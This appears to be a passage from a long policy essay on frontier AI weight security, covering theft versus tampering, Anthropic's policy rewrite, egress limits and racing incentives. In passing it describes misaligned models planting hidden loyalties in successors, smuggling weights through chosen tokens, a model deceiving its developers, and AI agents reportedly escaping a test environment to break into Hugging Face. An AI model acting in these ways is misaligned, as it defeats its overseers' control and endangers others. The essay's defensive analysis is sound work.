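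A pause could still be useful as a warning if it persuaded governments to act. Karnofsky doubts it would, because a company in his "grey zone" can't prove that its models are dangerous, and people would think it was raising a false alarm. He also thinks a company in the lead is the most credible one to propose that everyone slow down. He allows that a unilateral pause might be right in some future situations, but he doesn't want a company to promise one in advance.

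The last step is that unreachable goals harm risk assessment and ordinary security. Karnofsky now thinks a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. He compares this to running a 5K, where he would go faster by trying to beat his own record than by trying to beat the world record.

Even a harsh critic of Anthropic supports the first premise. The critic, who was the first to comment on Karnofsky's post, had told the company's employees for years that they could not protect the weights from state hacking programmes, and says nearly all of them dismissed the warning. The second premise rests mainly on Karnofsky's own reading of competitors he declines to name.

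Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model is a partial test of both premises. In February Karnofsky wrote that he didn't believe any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like this one. Six weeks is far short of the years Karnofsky had in mind, and Dario Amodei still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable. According to CyberScoop, Amodei meant the delay to encourage other companies to call for a larger halt, but suggested that Anthropic would not stand by while competitors passed it. If rivals use the six weeks to catch up, Karnofsky's second premise will look stronger.

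### Ten companies and one thief

In the interview, Karnofsky imagined ten AI companies with similarly capable models. If three of them had excellent protection against theft, the world would be hardly any safer, because a state that couldn't steal from those three would steal from one of the other seven. He thinks almost all of the benefit comes only when all ten are protected.

Tampering is different because each company that keeps its models free of it adds another reliable supplier of AI, whatever the others do. If an attacker sabotaged seven of the ten companies, or planted hidden instructions in their models, the other three would still have AI that behaves as it should, which is much better than no company having it.

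A small calculation shows the difference. Suppose a state tries to enter all ten companies, with a 50% chance of success against an unprotected company and a 5% chance against a protected one, and that the attempts are independent. If *k* companies are protected, the chance that the state steals nothing is

0.95^*k* × 0.5^(10 − *k*)

and the average number of companies it fails to tamper with is 0.95*k* + 0.5(10 − *k*).

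| Protected companies | Chance that the state steals nothing | Average number of untampered companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 6.4 |
| 7 | 9% | 8.2 |
| 9 | 32% | 9.1 |
| 10 | 60% | 9.5 |

Each protected company adds 0.45 to the average number of untampered companies, whether it is the first or the last. Against theft, protecting the first three companies raises the chance of complete success by less than one percentage point, while protecting the tenth raises it by 28 points.

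The calculation assumes that every model is equally valuable to a thief and that one theft is a complete failure. Both assumptions favour Karnofsky's conclusion, and the first is easier to dispute.

### From confidentiality to integrity

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he and others had long emphasised weight theft as the main risk, and that he was thinking about a shift from "extreme confidentiality to emphasising extreme integrity". He gave two reasons besides the ten-company argument.

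A company that protects the integrity of its models may recover some of the cost, because it could win a rival's customers by showing that its own models were free of tampering and the rival's were vulnerable. Customers gain much less from knowing that nobody has copied the model they use.

The other reason is that the attacker may be an AI. As models do more of the work of building their successors, a misaligned model could plant hidden loyalties in the next one. Protection against theft by foreign states doesn't deal with this, because the model is already inside the company and doesn't need to copy anything out.

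Many of the same measures make both copying and tampering harder, as Karnofsky acknowledges. Examples are vetted staff, isolated networks and signed code. Egress limits mainly prevent copying, while checks on training data and on changes to the weights mainly prevent tampering. A company that shifted its focus from copying to tampering would therefore keep much of the SL5 programme but change which parts it built first.

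The case for the shift has weak points. Customers can prefer the three sound companies only if they can identify them, and detecting poisoned data reliably is still a research problem. Seven compromised suppliers could also do great damage even if the three sound ones worked properly. A developer that discovers tampering can often restore a clean copy of the model, but it can't take back a stolen one. This favours confidentiality, especially for a model that is dangerous in anyone's hands.

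### How the argument became policy

In May 2025, Anthropic still presented strong weight security as its own obligation. It described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. For models that could compress two years of AI progress into one, the company required at least its "ASL-4" security standard, which would protect the weights against state-level attackers, and it expected that even stronger protection might be necessary. Anthropic had not yet worked out what ASL-4 would involve, but it called the policy's safeguards achievable with enough investment and planning.

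Under a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and created a serious risk for the world, since Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. If it did so, it would have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the American government to act.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite, and the resulting policy reflects Karnofsky's reasoning. In version 3.4, in force since 8 July, Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry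 should do.

For AI that automates or dramatically speeds up AI research, the industry recommendation is that even thieves backed by the strongest states should be unlikely to cause catastrophic harm with stolen weights. Anthropic expects this to mean security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". But SL4 is not meant to stop the strongest states' top-priority operations, which a model of this kind would probably attract. So even the part of the policy that Anthropic calls ambitious is one level short of SL5.

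Anthropic's plan for itself sets no security level for such models. The company promises to fund and complete "moonshot" research projects on protection against the best-resourced attackers, and to log and analyse all important work on AI development. By 2 April, about five weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had launched the projects and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals.

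Anthropic also made three promises that depend on its competitors:

- If it has a model past the AI-research threshold, or will soon have one, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protection, and delay until it does.
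- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The first promise is the most relevant to the ten-company argument because it commits Anthropic to act alone when it is clearly ahead. But the promise lapses once Anthropic itself no longer believes it has a significant lead. This now matters in practice, because Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the AI-research threshold. If a rival is only a few months behind, Anthropic can reasonably decide that the promise does not apply.

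The updates between February and July changed less. In April, version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought it should. In July, version 3.4 narrowed the threshold so that heavy use of AI in research no longer meets it if the overall pace of progress is steady or slowing.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI have made similar exceptions for competition. The table compares Anthropic's two policies with the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

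| Policy | Weight security for models that automate or greatly speed up AI research | If competitors do less |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | At least ASL-4, against state-level attackers | May lower its requirements, with a public admission of the risk |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Security research for itself; about SL4 recommended for the industry | Not bound by the industry recommendation |
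| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | About SL3 for models that speed up research, about SL4 for models that automate it | Adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar measures |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | A "High" security standard of its own; at the "Critical" level, a halt to development until it has specified adequate safeguards | May adjust its requirements, but says it would stay more protective than the other developer |

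OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level is stricter on paper than anything in Anthropic's current policy, but it applies only to the most extreme capabilities. Google DeepMind explains its exception much as Karnofsky does, arguing that some protections benefit society much less unless every developer of dangerous models adopts them.

When several companies make their security conditional on the others, each can wait for someone else to move first. Anthropic's second promise takes effect only if all relevant competitors can show strong safety measures, so one careless developer is enough to release Anthropic from it. Such promises could bind a group that already wanted to cooperate, but they don't help with the companies Karnofsky worries about most, which don't want to slow down.

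### Promises that a company can rewrite

Critics see the rewrite as a broken promise. The commenter on Karnofsky's post says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast". He says they presented its thresholds as explicit commitments that he should hold the company to. The written policy always allowed revisions, a weakness that AI Lab Watch had pointed out in all such policies, but he says people who predicted a revision were dismissed and insulted.

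Karnofsky accepts much of this. He takes significant responsibility for the change and says Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing on its own. But he thinks the old policy worked mainly because staff knew that leaders publicly supported a goal and would be embarrassed to miss it. He thinks this can work without the threat of a pause.

There is some evidence for his view. In February, Anthropic set a goal of building a method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters that would do at least as well as all its outside bug hunters combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished in October, almost three months ahead of its target date. But that goal had a clear technical path, which protecting the weights against the strongest states does not yet have. The company could meet its goal of launching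 the moonshot projects mostly because it only had to start them.

If a company can revise its promises when they become expensive to keep, outsiders can put little trust in a promise to build strong security later. They can rely much more on chips, buildings and trained staff that already exist. Karnofsky's argument therefore weakens the case for pledges to reach SL5 by a certain threshold, but it gives people who fear theft another reason to want the slow parts of the work done early.

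### When one company is ahead

The ten-company argument depends on the ten models being similarly capable. If one company is well ahead, a thief who can't get its model can only get a weaker one, so the leader's security helps even if the other companies' security is poor. By the formula from the section on stolen weights, a model one month behind has about 82% of the leader's time horizon, and a model three months behind has 56%.

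Recent history mostly supports Karnofsky, since the leading American companies have stayed within a few months of one another in capability. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models both made large jumps in hacking skill in April 2026, so a thief who failed at one company could have tried the other.

The gap could widen, though. Suppose Anthropic started three months ahead and moved at twice the historical pace, as METR estimated, while its rivals kept to the historical pace. After six months, it would be nine months of ordinary progress ahead. Rivals also use AI to speed up their research, so the real gap would probably grow more slowly. But automating AI research makes a large lead plausible and also makes a stolen model most valuable, so the ten-company argument may fail when theft matters most.

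Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that the United States might get a better agreement with other countries to limit the AI race if it were well ahead when it offered one. A rival that stole the leader's weights would remove much of that advantage, so anyone who wants to bargain from a lead has to protect the weights.

### Thieves who cannot switch

Protection against insiders works even if no rival adopts it, because an employee with access to one company's weights can't steal another's. But in May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 security, Anthropic changed that standard so it no longer covered insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process weights. It reasoned that the danger its biological threshold described came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) was more likely to cause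 this than theft by one of a few employees.

Even the strongest states mount only a handful of top-priority operations a year, so they cannot switch targets freely. If every company reached SL4, a state would have to use one of those operations on each model it wanted, and less capable thieves would mostly fail everywhere. Because thieves can choose the weakest target, the industry has a reason to raise all its members to SL4 before any of them reaches SL5, but a single company has less reason to go to SL4 by itself.

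### What one company can do for the rest

A company that works alone on security can still lower the cost for others. Chip makers sell to the whole industry, so if one large customer persuades them to build in protection for weights, its rivals can buy the same chips. Research results can spread too. If the early research costs $300 million (the invented figure from the section on forecasts), ten companies would spend $3 billion in total if each repeated it, but only $300 million if they shared it.

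This fits Karnofsky's general view that a frontier company can reduce risk by developing cheap safety measures that others will copy. He doesn't expect this to happen with SL5, which is not cheap. But the research is meant to make it cheaper, so his objection applies more to deploying SL5 alone than to working out how to do it.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how good practices spread through competition for staff. When recruits choose Anthropic for a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in it. He says this works best for the leading company. His evidence is his own hiring experience. Weight security may not spread well this way, because few engineers will choose an employer for security measures such as interviews with their friends and escorts around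 the building.

Law is a more promising route. Karnofsky has seen in policy discussions that officials find it much easier to require what companies already do than what nobody does. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, voluntary safety policies have already served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Karnofsky thinks those laws come nowhere near requiring ambitious safeguards. A company that ran even one strong model at SL4 without ruining its business would give lawmakers something specific to require.

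### Rules that bind everyone

Binding rules would remove most of the objection. If every developer had to reach the same level of security before training a dangerous model, none would fall behind the others by doing so, and a thief could not steal from a less careful company instead. According to Anthropic's industry recommendations, companies or states that followed a credible safety regime would also not need to treat one another as threats to their weights, so each would need less security.

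Amodei now wants legislation to control the pace of AI development. CyberScoop reports that he prefers pauses in training to limits on computing power, because a company can end a pause by building better safeguards. He suggests that a federal centre could decide when a pause is warranted. Congress has not passed such a law, and an American law would not bind Chinese developers.

Even so, if the law made every American company protect its weights, a foreign thief's best alternative would be a Chinese model, and the best downloadable ones are about three to seven months behind. The law would keep theft from closing that gap. Without it, a single company's security protects only its lead over its nearest unprotected rival, which may be a few weeks.

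People who expect the leading companies to stay close together without binding rules have good reason to agree with Karnofsky and put integrity and ordinary security first. Anyone who instead expects one company to pull ahead has good reason to want the leading company to start on the slow parts of SL5 now. So does anyone who expects a law within a few years, because the law could not demand a level of security that nobody knew how to build.

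## The objection that early hardening slows safety research

If a law required strict security of every developer, no company would fall behind its competitors by adopting it, but researchers would still have to wait for approvals and work with less data and fewer colleagues. People who raise this objection worry most about the effect on safety researchers. If early hardening holds back their work, companies could end up with well-guarded models that nobody knows how to control.

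### Why safety research might suffer most

Engineers have no general theory of how to make a powerful model safe, so most safety research consists of experiments on the strongest model available. Researchers try a training method and see how the model responds. In work on AI control, they design safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to get around them, then look for flaws. Others study how to monitor models, or how people can supervise work they can't check themselves. Safety research goes faster when many people can run varied experiments on the newest model, but every extra person with access gives a thief another way to steal the weights.

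Strict security would slow safety researchers in several ways. They might need approval before running an experiment or using a new tool. Rules on outgoing data might block results that could reveal something about the weights. This would especially hurt interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers could discuss their ideas with fewer people and would see fewer results from other teams. A company that didn't yet trust its newest model might also refuse to let it assist them on the secure network, which would slow research more as models became better researchers.

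Strict security would slow work on making models more capable too, so the objection depends on which kind of research slows more. Suppose the rules cut the speed of safety research to a fraction *s* of what it was and the speed of capabilities research to a fraction *c*. The amount of safety work finished by the time a model of a given ability arrives then changes by a factor of

*s* / *c*

If both speeds fall to 70%, the factor is 1, and the company reaches each new model later but has done as much safety work by then as it would have without the slowdown. If safety research falls to 60% and capabilities research to 80%, the factor is 0.75, so the company has done a quarter less safety work when the model arrives. If rivals without strict rules set the pace, *c* is effectively 1, and the same fall in safety research means 40% less safety work.

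Nobody has measured *s* or *c*, but *s* is plausibly lower. Engineers can test many training improvements on small models and scale up the ones that work, whereas skilled deception may appear only in the strongest models.

Some people who expect a large slowdown still want the security because they think a company building something that could cause extreme harm should accept slower research. Security also protects the research. An intruder who could alter training data might plant a hidden weakness in a model that monitors other models, and the company would then trust a safeguard that no longer worked.

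### How security slows a company

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, uses "security doomers" to mean people who think either that nobody can protect AI systems from the strongest states or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He considers their view reasonable but doesn't share it.

Brundage thinks the main drawback of security is lost time, not money. Employees get annoyed when a company asks them to use a work phone, and more so when it asks them to leave their electronics outside the office. Some find it harder to contribute when fewer people can open the weights, and fewer people look at each problem when a company divides up its knowledge. He says no company could accept a measure that halved its speed (a hypothetical figure, not an estimate) or annoyed researchers so much that they left for a competitor.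 He thinks most measures are much less disruptive than that, but that introducing them all at once would be very disruptive. Companies therefore tighten their rules gradually, which means they have to start earlier.

Brundage agrees with Thiergart that American AI companies could not require everyone to have a security clearance, because so many of their key people are not citizens.

In June 2026 the US government briefly imposed something similar. The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. According to Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, applying such a rule generally would make frontier development unprofitable and possibly illegal, because so many foreigners work on these models at all the major companies.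 Two weeks after the order, the government allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*). The order restricted use of the models rather than protecting their weights from theft, but a clearance rule would shut out many of the same people.

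A company could vet foreign staff instead of excluding them. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, a presidential memorandum issued a week before the order told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their most advanced models. The listed assistance includes help with vetting staff.

### What each kind of research needs

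Strict security hinders some kinds of safety research far more than others. The table sorts the research by the access it needs. Activations are the internal numbers a model computes while producing an answer.

| Access | Safety research that needs it | Effect of strict security |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Tests for dangerous abilities, searches for jailbreaks, much of the work on control | Small, if the interface is good and approvals are quick |
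| Fine-tuning it through an interface | Measuring what a model can do once its refusals are gone; trying out safety training | Moderate, because someone has to check the training data that researchers bring in |
| Reading its activations | Lie detectors and other interpretability work | Severe if the activations have to leave the secure network, much smaller if the analysis runs inside it |
| Holding the weights | Experiments that no interface supports, such as rebuilding part of the model | Close to a ban for all but a few people |

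Brundage's main reply to the doomers is that almost all uses of AI, even by researchers at the companies, require no direct access to the weights. Customers can already fine-tune some models without such access. He also thinks companies should not try to protect most of their algorithmic secrets, because preventing leaks would cost too much.

Researchers can study some of a model's internals without holding its weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes interfaces that run an analysis for the researcher without giving them access to the weights. Such interfaces can still leak information about the model. For example, an outsider who sees the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word may be able to work out parts of its design.

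Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much an auditor gains from deeper access to a model. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit, and varied the probes' depth of access, number of queries and size.

- Some probes estimated how differently a simple classifier treated two groups of people. More queries and larger probes helped them more than deeper access did.
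- Others had to notice when a developer passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another. Here access to the model's internals was decisive.
- The rest had to detect lies told by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Seeing one hidden layer of the model made the main difference, and on kinds of lie that the probes had not met in training, deeper access did not always help.

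For the lie detectors, an interface that returned a model's answers and the activations of one layer would have been almost as useful as the weights. But Goyal and colleagues tested the probes on well-defined tasks, in models much smaller than frontier models. Someone exploring a new model for problems nobody has thought of may need more access than that.

### What fits through an egress limit

An egress limit can greatly slow a thief while hardly affecting someone who only needs to read a model's answers. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters of two bytes each, so its weights fill 2 terabytes. At 100 gigabits a second, a thief could copy them out in 160 seconds. With an egress limit of 1 gigabyte a day, copying them would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years.

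One gigabyte also holds about 250 million tokens of text, at roughly four bytes per token. If 500 researchers shared that allowance each day, each could take out half a million tokens, or several novels' worth.

The thief could first compress the weights to half a byte per parameter, with some loss of quality. The same model would then fill 500 gigabytes and take 500 days to copy. By then, according to the formula in the section on stolen weights, the stolen model could complete tasks only about 4% as long as the newest models could. If the thief could use only a tenth of the allowance in order to hide in ordinary traffic, copying would take almost 14 years.

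The same limit restricts interpretability research much more. If a model represents each token as 10,000 two-byte numbers in every layer, one layer's activations take up 20 kilobytes per token, about 5,000 times as much as the text. A gigabyte a day would cover one layer's activations for 50,000 tokens, or a hundred layers' activations for 500 tokens, about a page.

Researchers can avoid most of this problem by doing the processing next to the weights, as Thiergart and colleagues suggest, and taking out only the result. The largest lie-detecting probe that Goyal and colleagues trained had 30,000 parameters, which would take up 60 kilobytes at two bytes each. A company that wants interpretability research to continue under a tight limit therefore has to provide computers and good software inside the enclave.

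Incoming data is harder to manage than outgoing data, because an experiment with small results may still need large amounts of outside data, and someone has to check all of it for hidden attacks. Holden Karnofsky's proposed shift from preventing theft to preventing tampering could therefore slow researchers more than limits on outgoing data do.

### Why a public service needs something else

A popular chatbot could not run under a data-transfer limit of 1 gigabyte a day. According to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, companies that serve models to customers often have to move hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of their data centres. An intruder who controlled the servers could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers, for example by choosing between two equally natural words. If a service sent out 1,000 gigabytes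 a day, a one-terabyte model could leak in about a day.

The proposed defence is to check the model's answers. A language model calculates how likely each possible next token is, then uses random numbers to pick one. The same model with the same random numbers should pick the same tokens again, so a separate, trusted computer can rerun an answer and look for tokens the model should not have picked. Chips and software introduce small variations, so some mismatches occur without any theft, and a thief can still hide a little data among them.

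Rinberg and colleagues tested this check on open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On a 30-billion-parameter model, it cut the data a thief could smuggle out to less than 0.5% of what was otherwise possible. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days to leak, by which time a free model would probably have caught up with it. But the check can't stop a model built to reveal its own weights, because the trusted computer would produce the same answers.

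A company could therefore keep an unreleased model behind a tight limit on outgoing data and run its public models under looser protection. This would suit safety research inside the company, because the few hundred people who need the unreleased model produce little such data. Once the company released the model, protecting it would depend on this kind of answer-checking or an equivalent.

### Anthropic's egress controls

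When Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it said it had put preliminary egress controls in place, which limit how much data can leave its systems. It gave no figure for the limit, but it expects the limit to become low enough that a thief who had broken into much of the company's network would still find it very hard to copy the weights before anyone noticed. Anthropic also wrote that the controls help it prepare for keeping the weights on networks with no outside connection, which it may eventually have to do. According to its shorter account, the work has already made the company better at detecting and responding to attacks, because it had to find out what was leaving its systems before it could limit it.

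The company's two-person approval rule, under which permission to open the weights expires automatically, puts little burden on researchers who never need them.

### How large the slowdown is

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much strict security slows AI research. The available evidence is anonymous complaints and a company's statement about its own rules.

Anthropic reported that its new checks on code changes, which include extra reviews, strengthened security "without significantly reducing engineering velocity". It uses Claude to help with routine reviews. The company published no figures to support this claim, which covers only one group of its more than 100 security measures. Anthropic also did not design ASL-3 to stop the strongest states, so its experience is a poor guide to how much SL5 would slow research.

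OpenAI's staff had a worse experience. In July 2025, SiliconANGLE reported that the company had introduced fingerprint scans, cut part of its infrastructure off from outside networks and blocked internet connections by default. It had also limited which staff knew about which projects. This reportedly made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. One person familiar with the rules told the Financial Times, "You either had everything or nothing", according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. OpenAI has since refined the rules.

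The OpenAI complaints are mostly about secrecy between teams, which protects algorithmic insights more than weights. A company could avoid much of this friction by following Brundage's advice and guarding mainly its weights, but not if it also wanted to keep its research methods from a foreign state.

Strict security can also cause sudden shutdowns. In July 2004 the director of Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, suspended nearly all work there after two classified disks seemed to be missing and an intern was injured in a laser accident. Some work stayed suspended for months. Investigators later concluded that the disks had never existed, and officials never agreed on how much the shutdown had cost. AI companies under strict rules could face similar stoppages whenever something seemed to be missing, even if the rules barely slowed work on an ordinary day.

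A pilot site could measure how much early hardening slows research. A company could give similar projects to two teams, one inside a secure enclave and one outside it, and compare how long each takes to get from an idea to a result. Without a test like this, someone who expects a 10% slowdown and someone who expects 60% have no good way to settle the question.

### Researchers outside the companies

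Strict security could shut out the independent researchers who check companies' claims about their own models, though these researchers have little access to lose. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outsiders' access to model internals as "currently highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion.

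This changed little after a serious accident. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

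Outsiders sometimes cannot even use a new model as customers. In June the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol to customers it had approved. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in September Google withheld its strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being.

Fear of weight theft explains few of these limits. Goyal and colleagues say companies are reluctant to share access mainly because of trade secrets and privacy, and the government limited new models because of concerns about misuse. Outsiders would therefore gain little if companies put off hardening.

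Strong security could still make things worse by giving companies another reason to refuse outsiders access. Charnock and colleagues suggest the deepest access for models that are much more capable than their predecessors, and these models also most need protection from theft. They think companies can mostly manage this conflict with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and escorts for visitors. Technical tools can let outsiders study a model without seeing its weights or the company's secrets, but they are not yet efficient or convenient enough for reliable use at scale.

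If those tools improved, tighter security could lead to more outside access. A company that was confident its interface would not leak the weights would risk less by giving an auditor a month of access instead of a week.

### Building the interfaces first

The disagreement is mainly about whether companies can give researchers good interfaces before the rules tighten. If they can, most safety researchers will lose some time to approvals but keep nearly all the access they use. If the rules come first, researchers will have to use tools that nobody has tested on real research, probably during an emergency.

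Brundage wants governments and philanthropists to pay for shared software that lets employees query and fine-tune models without being able to take the weights. He admits that badly designed interfaces have let outsiders steal parts of models, but considers this a solvable technical problem. He also wants faster progress on confidential computing, which Gekker and colleagues still listed as work to be done in 2026.

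Improving the interfaces before imposing strict rules can save research time, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose strict rules slow safety research by 40% when the interfaces are poor and by 10% when they are good, and making them good takes 18 months of use. A company that imposes the rules in an emergency, while its interfaces are still poor, loses 7.2 months of safety research over the next 18 months. If it had spent the previous 18 months improving the interfaces, using 5% of its researchers' time, it would have lost 0.9 months before the emergency and 1.8 months after it, or 2.7 in total.

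If the emergency never came, the company would have wasted the 0.9 months, so preparing is worthwhile if the chance of needing the strict rules is more than one in six. This result depends on the two slowdown figures. If good interfaces hardly reduced the slowdown, the company would gain nothing by preparing.

AI may make security rules less of a burden. According to *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, companies will have powerful models during the period when security matters most, and these could make strict measures practical that would otherwise be too burdensome. For example, a model could review a request for access in seconds, where a colleague might take a day. Anthropic's use of Claude to check routine code changes is a modest early example. But some safety research is about whether such models can be trusted, and a model that was deceiving its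 developers could not be relied on to protect its own weights.

Some safety researchers will doubt that any interface is good enough, because it allows only the experiments its designers thought of. A researcher who notices something strange in a new model may want to study it in a way the interface doesn't support, and would then have to wait for engineers to add a feature. This problem shrinks as researchers use the interface and report what is missing, which is another reason to introduce one early, while they can still fall back on direct access to the weights.

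The objection is strongest against a company that expects a dangerous model within months and has no research interfaces ready. SL5-style rules would then slow safety research when it was most urgent, and the company might reasonably protect the weights with a tight egress limit and two-person approval without restricting the rest of its researchers' work. The objection is much weaker against a company that has a year or two, because building research tools for a secure enclave restricts nobody until the company decides to use the enclave.

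## The objection that strong security feeds secrecy and racing

Better research interfaces would help an AI company's staff and auditors, but voters, independent experts and rival governments also need some idea of how capable the company's models are. Critics fear that top-tier weight security would leave these outsiders less informed and make racing worse.

Critics make three arguments, and a person can accept one and reject the others. Secure weights may make winning the race more valuable. Rivals who can't see each other's models may assume the worst. And companies that get used to guarding their weights may start to hide what their models can do and what has gone wrong with them.

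### A bigger prize

*Peter Jordan's Quick takes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, few people would pay to train one, because every competitor would soon have it too. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build human-level AI "could essentially dominate everyone else", so everyone would have a huge incentive to race. Jordan suspects that each step towards making theft impossible makes racing more attractive.

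Security also makes losing worse, because the loser can no longer catch up by stealing the winner's model. Suppose a winner who keeps the model to itself gains *V*, the loser then suffers a loss of *D*, and the two end up level if the loser steals the model. If the chance of theft is *u*, the difference between winning and losing is

(1 − *u*) × (*V* + *D*)

If *V* and *D* are both 100 and the chance of theft is 80%, winning is worth 40 more than losing. If better security cuts the chance of theft to 20%, the difference rises to 160, so each side's incentive to win is four times as large.

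Jordan noticed a problem with his own argument, which implies that investors should have avoided OpenAI because states could almost certainly steal its models. Instead, they put $40 billion into the company in a single funding round. One explanation is that investors care about customers, and a foreign intelligence service with a stolen copy would take few from OpenAI. In that case, better security would hardly change how fast companies race. Governments might respond more strongly to better security, since they care whether a rival state has the model at all.

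The argument also depends on *V* being large. An article in Lawfare, a law and national security publication, calls the idea of an AI race flawed because military AI develops continuously, with no finish line, and others quickly copy and distil new knowledge. If that is right, even perfect weight security would not give the winner a lasting advantage. This reasoning is less convincing for a model that automates AI research, because its owner could use it to extend their lead.

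The formula leaves out how close the race is. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* models a race in which each competitor trades safety against performance, and an unsafe technology can cause a disaster that harms everyone. Such races are usually more dangerous when a small lead brings a large advantage. Weight security increases that advantage because it stops the loser from copying the winner. But it also lengthens the winner's lead, and a competitor that is far ahead can be careful without losing. Nobody has shown which effect is larger for AI.

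### Rivals who assume the worst

The most detailed public argument about secrecy and racing is in a thread on the forum LessWrong. tlevin, who works for a funder of AI policy research, started it by writing that policy for models able to dramatically speed up AI research comes down to transparency, so that the public knows such a model exists, and security, so that nobody can steal it, because theft would leave several competitors under pressure to rush.

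The LessWrong developer habryka thought racing gets worse when a country suspects that its rival has a decisive model but can't steal it to check. He guessed that the best outcome is for the major nations to have access to competing models. He wasn't confident about this, and said he didn't know whether stronger security would make the race better or worse.

He argues that uncertainty makes cautious people race. Suppose two countries have equally good models, but each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. If being behind would be disastrous, each invests more to guard against that possibility. Each then sees the other investing more and raises its own spending again. If they could see that they were level, neither would have a reason to start racing.

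However, *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, found that danger can increase when teams know more about one another's abilities. Learning that a rival is just behind may lead a team to cut corners on safety to stay in front, an incentive it wouldn't have if it didn't know how close the race was.

*d0themath's Shortform*, another LessWrong page, makes a comparison with missile defence. If a nuclear power were about to finish a shield that stopped all missiles, its enemies might attack first, because they would soon be unable to deter it by threatening to retaliate. Similarly, if the United States were close to AI with decisive military uses and China could not copy it, China would feel growing pressure to secure its aims while it still could. If copying were easy, that pressure would build more slowly.

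This argument concerns the country that is behind, which might turn to sabotage, so it gives some support to the protections against tampering that Thiergart and Karnofsky recommend. Hardening that suddenly shuts a rival out just as a decisive model appears would also alarm the rival more than hardening that was in place years earlier.

### Two rivals and a stolen model

In reply to habryka, tlevin worked through an example of how theft could start a race between two companies or countries, X and Y. X has a model that can do about 90% of the work of AI research. At full speed, X could use it to build a better model in four months and something close to superintelligence in another four, or eight months in all. Y has a fifth of X's computing power, so with X's weights it would need 20 months for each step, or 40 months in all.

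X would therefore win easily, but neither side knows these figures. X estimates that Y needs between 5 and 80 months for a step, and Y estimates that X needs between 1 and 16. Both think it quite possible that Y will win, and each fears the other winning enough to go as fast as it can. If one side promised to spend half its computing power on safety, the other could not check that it was doing so.

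If Y does not have the weights, it needs about 18 months, and probably between 12 and 24, to build a model as good as X's. Even on a pessimistic view, X then has 17 months, which is 12 plus the 5 it feared before. It could use more than half its computing power for safety, and it would have longer to negotiate with Y and work out how the two could check each other's promises.

The example has a mistake. The 5 months is X's lowest estimate for one of Y's two steps, so the figure for both steps should be at least 10 months, and X's pessimistic window without theft should be 22 months instead of 17. Security still adds 12 months.

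The example also lets us test habryka's point by working out how long X would have if it could see Y's real figures. The table uses the corrected numbers. The percentages show how much of its computing power X could spend on safety and still finish first, assuming that using half the power doubles the time X needs.

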